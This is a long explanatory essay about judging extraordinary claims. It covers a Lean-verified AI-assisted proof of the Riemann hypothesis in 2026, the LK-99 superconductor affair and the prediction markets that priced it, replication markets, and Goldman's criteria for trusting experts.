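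More famous problems followed, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In May an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about points in a plane. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Like P versus NP, it was one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

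A simple count works badly after a change like this. Suppose a reader had recorded 100 false claims that AI had solved a well-known open problem, followed by five true ones. Laplace's rule would give the next claim a 6 in 107 chance of being true, or about 6%. With only the last five claims, the rule would give 6 in 7, or 86%. The 6% estimate is based on a constant success rate, but the AI models of 2026 were much better than those behind the early failures.

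The recent successes in mathematics came with proofs that other people had checked, which was independent evidence that something had changed. LK-99 enthusiasts would also have liked to disregard old failures, but there had been no run of confirmed room-temperature superconductors in the months before LK-99.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. If each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, and the square root of a million is 1,000.

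On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found in under six weeks with the company's model, Claude. There was a four-page note but no paper. Claude's attempts to write out the argument in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean version, about 17 million lines of code.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the news got out when Scott Armstrong, a mathematical physicist in Paris, posted a screenshot of the note on Twitter with the words "@__alpoge__ ftw". Armstrong had heard about the proof from Tristan Buckmaster, who works with Alpöge. Before posting, he had asked whether there was a Lean version.

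The announcement resembled earlier failed claims in many ways. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Slashdot introduced its story, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with a list of its earlier headlines, including one about a claimed proof from 2008, and filed it under "what-are-the-odds dept." Maier thought this claim differed because Alpöge was a serious number theorist and a computer could check the proof.

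### The four checks

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formal proofs are checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. But "Lean accepted it" can mean several things, some of which offer little assurance.

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any such proof. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof passed on all four. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which human experts check. Because Buzzard published the questions before the announcement, nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

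The first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Lean can check a proof, but a person has to decide whether it proves the right statement. Buzzard gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Some statements are much harder to inspect. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib.

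This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a two-line definition that experts had vetted. In words, if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number other than the known exceptions (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then that number's real part is 1/2.

Next, the code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. An invalid step or a missing file would normally cause one. The difficulty is mostly practical. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company had to lend him a much larger one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof compiled on the day of the announcement. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled them too.

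Code can compile and still prove the wrong thing. An author might redefine a symbol so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. The P versus NP file whose theorem contained only the word "True" would have compiled. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that took the statement of the Riemann hypothesis directly from Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. Sutherland also found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte.

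Lean itself might still have accepted a false proof. Its kernel, the small program that checks every logical step, has had bugs that allowed proofs that 0 = 1. The volunteers therefore exported the finished proof as plain data, so that no malicious code hidden in the original could run, and gave it to several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Those checkers accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. Outdated versions of these two could not process one feature of Alpöge's proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it.

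Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A day later it had passed all six checkers Rubinstein ran.

### Why the checks outweighed the record

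Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis was expected to be right, that a correct Lean proof would pass all four checks, and that 1 in 100,000 false ones would also pass. The odds that a proof is right start at 1 to 999. Passing the checks multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 100,000, which makes them about 100 to 1 in favour. Nobody knows the true error rate, but it would have to be as high as 1 in 1,000 to leave the proof at even odds. Such a high rate is hard to believe, because several independent programs would all have to miss the same error.

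OPERA's repeat measurement had shared the original's faulty cable, but the separately written checkers shared much less that could go wrong.

The checks also ruled out the unnoticed reasoning mistakes that had caused earlier proofs of the Riemann hypothesis to fail. Any such mistake would have stopped Alpöge's proof from compiling, so the long record of false proofs was no longer a good reference class for this one.

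How much doubt was reasonable depended on how many of the checks had finished. On the day of the announcement, before they were all done, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, was "not 100% sure" but bet that the proof would stand. Someone who gave it a 1% chance that morning was already underreacting, because a complete Lean proof from a serious number theorist is much better evidence than the usual paper from an unknown author. Waiting a day for the results was sensible. Once they were in, there was hardly any reason to doubt that the theorem was true.

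Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note contained "nonsensical statements" and that the proof did not answer the question "why?" This is a good reason not to stop at the Lean code, since mathematicians want to understand a result and use its ideas elsewhere. Aaronson expects that to take years. Rubinstein's guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. But a proof can be correct before anyone understands it, so the lack of an explanation was weak evidence that the theorem was false.

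Feelings may have made the two questions harder to separate. Seven weeks earlier, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard had compared mathematicians' reactions to AI with the stages of grief, and thought denial and anger were both common. Buzzard was excited about AI and admitted that some colleagues would reject this diagnosis. Such a diagnosis can easily become a way to avoid answering their arguments.

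Doubt can also spread without good evidence. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes a supposed debunking of the proof and the many people who amplified it. A claim that the experts have all been fooled is novel and exciting, so people may share it for the same reasons they share extraordinary scientific claims.

### The human manuscript

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians had a second proof to consider. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026), president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of the original, without using AI. Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been examining the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to spend another year on the writing before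 announcing it.

According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report, Masullo had worked on the proof for 12 years, and it covered a wider class of functions than Alpöge's. Masullo and Conrad knew the proof still had some gaps.

Some mathematicians preferred it immediately. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) contrasted a "very serious proof attempt" that was holding up under review with "something inscrutable" from proprietary technology, and added, "I know what I'll be reading." This makes sense as a choice of reading, but it would have been backwards as a judgement about which proof was more likely to be correct.

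About eight hours after the first announcement, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in the draft with the help of different AI models. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes the update. IANS (2026) reported Vakil's view that Masullo would have to resolve these problems before mathematicians could accept the proof. According to Quanta Magazine, many number theorists had already been withholding judgement because an earlier proof that Masullo had worked on did not hold up.

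An expert's favourable view after months of reading is real evidence, but it is much weaker than the four checks. Suppose that 1 in 20 serious attempts of this kind is right, and that an expert partway through would be optimistic about 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the flawed ones. The expert's optimism then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the draft's chance of being right from 5% to about 19%. The approach in Masullo's draft may still work despite the draft's problems, since Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a gap, which was later repaired.

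Masullo's manuscript therefore looked more trustworthy than Alpöge's code. The manuscript had a respected reader, a readable argument and an unhurried plan for publication. The code came out through a joke on Twitter, and its author had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Such signs are often reliable, but here a reader who judged by them would have trusted the wrong one.

### What forecasters had expected

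One week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that their forecast had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz adds that many of them don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

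Other forecasts were no better. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Claude did worse than any of them. Asked about a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. If the chance stayed constant, Claude's answer would mean an average wait of about 220 years, while the Metaculus forecast of even odds of a proof by 2035 would mean a little under 1% in any 40 days. That is nearly 20 times Claude's figure and above the limit it considered reasonable. The comparison is rough, since forecasters who expected AI to improve would have put less of the probability in the first few weeks.

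Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence. People seldom ask how likely a 167-year-old problem is to be solved within 40 days unless they have heard something about it.

The proof alone does not show that forecasters were wrong to expect a long wait. Alpöge's timeline of the work ends on 16 November, so nobody had a finished proof a week before the announcement. A 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year could have been about right.

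The case for calling the later dates an underreaction is stronger. By mid-November AI had resolved the unit distance conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Aaronson, it had also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the relevant zeros lie within 3/8 of the line where the full hypothesis puts them. Meanwhile, the Metaculus date had been moving steadily closer, so anyone watching it since July could have guessed the direction of the next revision. People who use all the evidence shouldn't be able to make that prediction about their own forecasts.

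Aaronson had drawn a more cautious lesson from the same results. The evening before the announcement, someone at dinner asked him whether AI was still several years away from proving the hypothesis. He told them not to be sure of such things anymore.

### From 5% to over 50% on P versus NP

After the announcement, the writer Patrick McKenzie noticed that a real-money prediction market's odds of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz quoted him and called the jump "an overreaction."

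Going from 5% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19, meaning the Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if someone is about to resolve P versus NP as if nobody is. Faster progress in AI would make both results more likely, so a ratio that high isn't absurd. But one of the experts Torres cites thought the Riemann proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and it is unclear how much of that would help with a question about the limits of computation.

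Mowshowitz thought the old price of 5% had been too low, and he had no strong opinion about the new price for 2028. If 5% was too low, part of the jump corrected an earlier underreaction. The price could have moved further than the news alone justified and still ended up near the right level.

He was more confident that the market was wrong about other dates. Traders gave a 16% chance that somebody would resolve the problem within the next 37 days, which he thought was too high, while the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed too low. A 16% chance every 37 days would imply about an 85% chance before 2028, well above what the traders seem to have believed. The prices were consistent only if an immediate solution was especially likely, perhaps because some company already had one and hadn't announced it, which was an understandable suspicion after the events of that week.

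### Retractions with and without Lean

Aaronson gave another reason to trust the Riemann proof. No AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, but several without one had.

The best-known retractions came from OpenAI's 6 October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code.

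This is weak statistical evidence. The three withdrawals had the same cause, so they count as one case. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, so a manuscript picked at random would have had none about 55% of the time. Most of the manuscripts were also only weeks old, and few people can have read them closely. Aaronson's pattern is convincing mainly because a sign error that breaks an argument also stops the formal version of that argument from compiling.

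The label "checked in Lean" can still mislead. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so the theorem can be true even if the written proof is wrong.

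Lean would not have prevented the embarrassment of October 2025 either. Even if every solution GPT-5 found was correct, it was a mistake to call them new. Bloom was able to point that out because he knew what "open" meant on his own website.

### Why laboratories have no equivalent

A Lean file contains everything a checker needs. Sutherland put the exported proof online, so anyone with a large enough computer can run the same programs on the same data and get the same answer. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check an important proof, but this time they needed a day.

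A superconductivity preprint only describes what happened in a laboratory. No program can tell from it whether the powder contained copper sulfide, whether an electrical contact was blocking the current, or whether the recipe is missing a step. Software can check the calculations, but it would not have found OPERA's loose cable, and every line of Griffin's calculation could be correct without showing where the copper atoms sit in a real crystal.

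Mathematics has a similar problem, but only in Buzzard's first question, where a person has to compare the formal statement with its intended meaning. For the Riemann hypothesis that meant reading two lines, whereas LK-99 would have required comparing a description with the material itself, as replication does.

Unreported failures also matter much less for a machine-checked proof than for a laboratory result. If only one of 100 laboratories succeeds, its result could easily be a false zero. If an AI model fails in 99 of 100 attempts at a proof, the one that passes the check is still a proof.

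So the Riemann proof overcame its bad record quickly, but that is no reason to expect the next superconductor claim to do the same. A single replication might have a likelihood ratio of 17, as in the earlier example, compared with the 100,000 assumed here for the four checks. Replication also takes time and materials. Sutherland had compiled Alpöge's proof before noon on the first day, while the chemists in Stuttgart needed about three weeks to show that pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators.

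## Did prediction markets judge better than the crowd?

While chemists were working out what was wrong with LK-99, other people were betting on whether it was a superconductor. A contract in a prediction market typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price can be read as a probability. If the price is wrong, anyone who knows better can profit by betting against it, which should push it towards the right level.

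Prediction market traders were more sceptical of LK-99 than its loudest enthusiasts, but the markets corrected slowly. In *My current LK99 questions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that he first got involved because people online were confident that the material worked, while market prices implied a much lower probability. Even so, for about two weeks the prices were probably several times higher than the evidence supported.

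### What people were betting on

The main market was Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), where users traded 55 million mana, a play currency. The answer would be yes only if someone showed convincingly that LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A preprint could provide the evidence. The rules allowed chemists to remove impurities such as copper sulfide, but not to replace the copper with gold.

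Polymarket, where people bet with a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, had a stricter rule. According to Scrapbox's *Polymarket*, the rule required at least two replications by the end of 2023 from researchers unconnected with the Korean team.

The contract on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, covered any material that superconducted above 296 kelvin (23 °C), not just LK-99. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2023) required a paper in a well-ranked, peer-reviewed journal, from an institution other than those behind LK-99. The rules did not require the material to superconduct at ordinary pressure, as Manifold's play-money copy of the contract, *Room-temp superconductor reported in major journal by end of 2024?*, points out.

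Metaculus combines the probabilities its users enter rather than running a market. Its question *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) resolved as "no" on 1 August. Another question, *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), opened the same day.

### How high the prices went

| Date in 2023 | Forecast | News at about that time |
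|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Manifold and Polymarket 25–30%; Metaculus 10% for the first attempt | First two failed replications |
| First days of August | Manifold in the high 30s; Polymarket and Kalshi reportedly in the 40s to 50s | Griffin's calculation; new levitation video from China |
| Slightly later | Polymarket 26% | More videos and claimed replications |
| 9 August | Manifold and Polymarket about 10% | Copper sulfide explanation |
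| 28 August | 5–10% | Pure crystals found to be insulators |

The figure for 31 July comes from a reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander followed the markets closely, and in that day's post, *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, he noted that the Manifold and Polymarket prices were within one percentage point of each other. He suspected that Metaculus was lower because its question covered only the first attempt. This makes sense, because if LK-99 had a 27% chance of being real, and a first attempt with the vague recipe had a 37% chance of working if it was real, the right forecast for Metaculus was 10%.

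People disagree about how high the markets' prices peaked. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), Alexander wrote that Polymarket and Kalshi had both reached "the 40s to 50s", while a Manifold employee wrote that the price on Manifold's main market had stayed "well below 40%". Both can be roughly right, because they were describing different websites. A note from 9 August, kept on an archive page of Alexander's posts titled *LK-99*, puts Manifold and Polymarket in the high 30s the week before.

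The peak was also short. Saleem's *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor* put Polymarket's price at 26% a few days after Griffin's paper appeared, so people who looked at different times saw very different numbers. Peaks in the high 30s on Manifold and in the 40s on the real-money markets, perhaps reaching 50% for a few hours, would fit all of these accounts.

Differences in the rules don't explain why the real-money prices were higher. Polymarket required two replications and gave researchers a year less than Manifold did, so its price should have been lower than Manifold's. Kalshi's contract allowed for other materials, but another team was very unlikely to publish a confirmed room-temperature superconductor within 17 months.

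### Did the prices follow the excitement?

At the end of August, Alexander concluded that the markets had been "dumb". The smartest physicists he knew had all been very sceptical, while the prices had followed the media. Using real money hadn't helped. He thought there was too little money from informed bettors to outweigh people who wanted to bet on something exciting.

The timing partly supports him. Specialists had given their reasons for doubt by 27 July, yet four days later the price was above 25%. It then rose just after the first two replications failed. Yudkowsky remembers a large jump immediately after Andrew Cote, an engineer who works on superconducting magnets, promoted Griffin's calculation on Twitter. Cote presented the result as very unlikely unless LK-99 was a superconductor. A forum thread, *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity*, links the rise to the theoretical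 papers and to a video from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in which a flake of LK-99 partly levitated.

But the traders' starting price of 27% is harder to defend than the jump that followed. If the original video doubled the odds, that price implies a prior of about 16%, eight times the 2% that the record of similar claims suggests. Going from 27% to 38% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, close to the 1.5 suggested earlier for Griffin's calculation. Going from 27% to 50% takes 2.7, which is too high but not absurd given that a new video came out the same day.

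The movement test supports the same conclusion. The price went from 27% to 50%, 26%, 10% and finally zero, which is a movement of about 0.15, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.20. Daily prices would add some movement, but on these figures the swings weren't excessive. The traders seem to have neglected the base rate more than they overreacted to the news.

### Is this only hindsight?

One commenter on Hoel's article about LK-99, discussed below, argued that the answer seems obvious only in hindsight, and that many experts must have found the claim plausible because teams all over China were racing to replicate it. The race is weak evidence that experts believed the claim, since a test can be worth running even at a 1% chance of success. The specialists had also published their doubts before the replications failed, although none gave a probability.

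The charge applies more strongly to Alexander himself. On 31 July he wrote that the close agreement between Manifold and Polymarket suggested the markets "really are doing their job". The agreement was weak evidence of this, because traders on each site could see the other's price.

Still, Alexander had bet against LK-99 at the time, with 10,000 mana on Manifold and $100 on Kalshi. He made $30 on Kalshi, which implies he bought when "yes" was priced in the 20s. That is good evidence that he thought even 25% was too high, but not that he recognized the peak. Other people thought the price was too low. Saleem argued that there was "quite a lot of room for optimism" and counted at least five successful replications, most of them with tiny samples.

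Alexander's other evidence was a list of the biggest bettors. Those who bet "no" included two Manifold founders, several of the site's most successful traders, the superforecaster Peter Wildeford, Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz. He found nobody comparable on the "yes" side. The list is weaker evidence because it dates from late August, when some traders may have ranked higher thanks to their LK-99 profits. But others, such as Wildeford, had earned their reputations elsewhere, so a reader could have given their bets extra weight at the time.

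### Did more traders make it worse?

When readers of Erik Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, blamed thin trading for the poor forecast, he replied that "the more people, the worse it was." He said the LK-99 market was busier than an earlier one about a superconductivity paper in *Nature* but produced a worse forecast.

LK-99 did bring newcomers to Manifold, which told its investors that the affair had been its largest growth event, with 277,000 visitors in 30 days. The comparison with the *Nature* paper is weaker. If Hoel meant Ranga Dias's claim of March 2023, traders had an extra reason for doubt, because the journal had already retracted an earlier paper by Dias. The exciting news about LK-99 could also have raised both the price and the number of traders, so the newcomers may not have caused the whole error.

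The Manifold employee replied to Hoel and accepted much of the criticism. The employee said the price had been consistently too high because, for a week or so, newcomers from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders, and compared this with the 2020 US presidential primaries, when Andrew Yang's unusually online supporters pushed up his price on another site. The employee had made the largest profit on the market, worth about $2,000.

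According to the same reply, twice as many people bet "yes" as "no", but the average "no" bettor staked about three times as much. Part of that difference comes from the share prices. At a price of 40%, a "yes" share costs 40 cents and a "no" share 60 cents, so the "no" side has to put up 1.5 times as much money for the same number of shares. With half as many people on that side, each stakes three times as much but holds only twice as many shares. A simple vote among the traders would have gone two to one for "yes", so weighting by money brought the forecast closer to the truth, though it still gave "yes" too high a probability.

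Bets did not always reflect what users thought would happen. Near the end, when the price was about 1%, one user was still buying "yes" and explained that they were "trying to will this into reality".

The employee's last argument was that markets create a record of who was right. Manifold's market did, and its most successful trader made 281,600 mana. But a single market is a poor test of a trader's judgment, since someone who bets against every dramatic claim without reading it will nearly always win. The record also comes too late to help the market that produced it, though it could improve later forecasts if good traders gain money and influence, as Alexander hoped.

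### Why sceptics didn't correct the price at once

At a price of 40%, a sceptic who thought LK-99 had a 2% chance could buy "no" for 60 cents and expect to get back 98 cents, an expected gain of 63%. It seems strange that nobody with plenty of money forced the price down within hours.

Part of the reason is that large bets were hard to place. Polymarket had agreed with the US regulator not to serve Americans, and its users had to buy cryptocurrency before they could bet. Kalshi listed its contract only on the evening of 2 August, and Alexander says he would have bet more there if moving money into his account had not taken so long. Kalshi also limited each member's possible loss to $25,000, so a sceptic could have earned at most about $16,700 at that price. Manifold paid winners in mana, which gave a superconductivity expert little reason to open an account.

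There was also little money to win, as Polymarket had attracted just over $1 million in bets by early August. Saleem warned that such a small market would be easy to manipulate, especially when people could profit from Korean shares linked to LK-99. Nobody seems to have shown that anyone manipulated it, but a modest number of enthusiasts can move a market that small even without manipulation.

Traders usually have to leave their money in a market until it resolves, which matters more at low prices. Suppose a sceptic in late August 2023 could earn 5% a year in a savings account, or about 7% by the end of 2024. A "no" contract that will be worth 98 cents on average is then worth buying only below about 92 cents, so the price of "yes" could stay at 8% even if every trader thought the true chance was 2%. This may explain much of the 5–10% that Alexander reported on 28 August, but it can't explain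 40%. Manifold reduced the problem for a time by lending traders back part of their stakes.

Hype can keep a share overpriced for years, but a prediction contract has a deadline, so anyone who bet against LK-99 and could afford to wait was going to be paid. Prices also fell to about 10% by 9 August, five days before the result on pure crystals. Someone who checked only then would have got a fairly good forecast.

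### Markets among researchers

The economist Robin Hanson proposed betting on scientific questions long before LK-99, and researchers have since tested the idea on replications. In the first large test, published by Anna Dreber and colleagues in 2015, psychologists traded contracts on whether other teams would replicate published studies. The final prices correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of the 41 completed replications. In a 2018 project led by Colin Camerer, which repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the markets predicted 86% correctly.

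Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects and found that the markets were right 73% of the time. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that the markets were right in 76 of 104 cases, and surveys of researchers in 68 of 103. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking researchers at all, because market prices and average survey answers correlated almost equally well with the results (0.58 and 0.56).

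These markets can also help researchers choose which experiments to repeat. For *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, published in 2024, social scientists traded on 41 online experiments, knowing that the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest would be repeated. Ten of the top 12 replicated, but only four of the bottom 12 did.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem because they count a forecast as right if the price was above 50% for a study that replicated or below 50% for one that didn't. By that standard, a price of 38% for LK-99 was a correct prediction. The Brier score is a stricter measure. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

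*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) reports that the markets scored 0.220, where lower is better, and overestimated the chance that findings would replicate. A formula that used only each study's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, did slightly better, at 0.216. In experimental economics, a result that just passes the usual threshold of 0.05 has about a one in four chance of replicating, so traders could have learned a lot from the p-value alone.

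Replication markets avoided many of the problems of the LK-99 markets. About half of the studies replicated, so traders who started near even odds were close to the right base rate, whereas even odds were far too high for LK-99. The organisers also recruited researchers from the relevant fields as traders, rather than attracting thousands of enthusiasts through a viral video.

Questions about planned replications were also easier to settle than the one about LK-99. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* explains that markets work best when somebody can judge the outcome objectively at a set time, while scientists usually come to accept or reject a hypothesis gradually. A planned replication has a fixed method and an agreed definition of success. The creator of Manifold's LK-99 market had to keep clarifying its criteria and reserved the right to settle it at a probability if experts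 disagreed.

Forecasters can also seem more accurate when the experiments improve. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* suggests that forecasts were more accurate in later projects partly because the replications were larger and so less likely to miss a real effect. Forecasters can't predict when a small replication will miss a real effect by chance.

### How reliable are public markets now?

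Public prediction markets have grown greatly since 2023, and researchers can now check their calibration, meaning whether events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Calibration varies with the subject and with when the price is checked.

Prediction markets are good at forecasting elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi and Polymarket beat every poll-based model in the national presidential race. The markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days on Kalshi and attracted little money, did worse. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets on both sites tend to be too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply.

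*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million sports trades on Kalshi. Prices matched results almost perfectly midway through a contract's life but became much less reliable as the contract neared its end.

Manifold's tendency to overprice new markets is more relevant to LK-99. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that prices three days after each market opened were about eight percentage points too high on average. The gap almost disappeared by the end. New Year's resolutions probably account for some of it, because Manifold hosted thousands of markets on them and people kept only about 16%. The analysis also left out short-lived markets and those with very few traders, which nobody could have identified reliably in advance. Its author accepted this criticism. Even an average bias of eight points would explain only part of LK-99's price.

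The same analysis offers some support for Hoel. Accuracy improved with the amount traded up to about 10,000 mana, but not beyond that. Asterisk (2026) found a similar limit in several thousand Kalshi and Polymarket markets on useful subjects, where more trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. This may be because entertaining questions attract uninformed traders first and experts later, which is close to what the Manifold employee described.

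The LK-99 markets lasted longer than 90 days, and more trading seems to make markets of that length more accurate. But Asterisk measured prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. The LK-99 prices had already collapsed by those dates, so even a very good score would not show how accurate they were in the first two weeks.

Markets on scientific questions in 2026 show the same contrast between familiar subjects and sudden news. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that in June Polymarket gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record, close to climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's estimate of 28%. Temperature forecasters have decades of data and get new figures every month.

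In May, after an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, Polymarket's price for a hantavirus pandemic being declared that year was 19%. It fell to 5% within weeks, and a specialist told the magazine that the chance of a global outbreak was "very, very low". The initial price appears to have been too high, even though about $14 million had changed hands, many times what Polymarket had attracted for LK-99 by early August 2023. The fall alone doesn't prove this, because a pandemic is harder to rule out early in an outbreak.

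## How can a non-specialist judge a claim they cannot evaluate technically?

Few people who followed LK-99 could have spotted an error in a graph of its resistance, and fewer still can follow a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Everyone else has to judge the people who make and dispute such claims. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman disagreed in *Experts* (2001), arguing that a novice can still have good grounds to think that an expert has such reasons, or that one expert's reasons are better than another's.

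### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to decide between them directly. The novice can look at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, biases and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each of them.

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to judge because the novice can't tell whether most of the technical statements in them are true. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and Goldman takes this as some sign that the first has greater expertise. He gives less weight to quick and fluent answers, since good debaters and coached witnesses can give those without knowing more. Unanswered objections can also mislead. When an amateur challenged LK-99's doubters to draw the faulty circuit that could explain the measurements, nobody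 fully did. A novice who judged by unanswered objections would have sided with the amateur, although the doubters turned out to be right.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that the holder has learned what they themselves believe. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. He cites Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals have plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Credentials also do little to separate true extraordinary claims from false ones, since Martin Fleischmann and Michael Atiyah both had excellent credentials.

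An expert's conflicts of interest are easier to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on the economics of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But experts on both sides of a dispute often have something to gain. A whole field can also share a bias that an outsider would have trouble noticing, for example if its members exaggerate their results to compete for funding.

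Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can sometimes check them, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be obvious to everyone later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which anyone there on the day will be able to verify. Someone who often gets such questions right must know something, especially when there are too many possible answers for lucky guesses. Experts with good records can then vouch for the people they train. But novices seldom have access to a record, and most physicists have never published a series of forecasts about surprising claims.

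### When agreement adds nothing

Counting experts seems like an obvious way to settle a dispute, but Goldman shows that it can fail even when every expert is reliable. Suppose expert A believes a claim and expert B agrees. The likelihood ratio from both beliefs together is

ratio from A's belief × (chance that B agrees with A if the claim is true ÷ chance that B agrees with A if it is false)

Suppose A accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so A is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true. If B repeats whatever A says, the two are still only four times as likely to both accept a claim if it is true. The same holds if B repeats A only 40% of the time, as long as B is equally likely to do so whether A is right or wrong. But if B examines A's work and endorses 90% of A's true conclusions and only 30% of the false ones, B is three times as likely to agree when A is right.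 Both are then twelve times as likely to accept a claim if it is true.

B can add evidence by running a separate experiment or by checking A's argument for flaws, as long as B has some chance of catching A's mistakes. With these numbers, three experts who each reached their conclusion separately would have a combined ratio of 64, while A and a hundred people who always agree with A would still have a ratio of 4.

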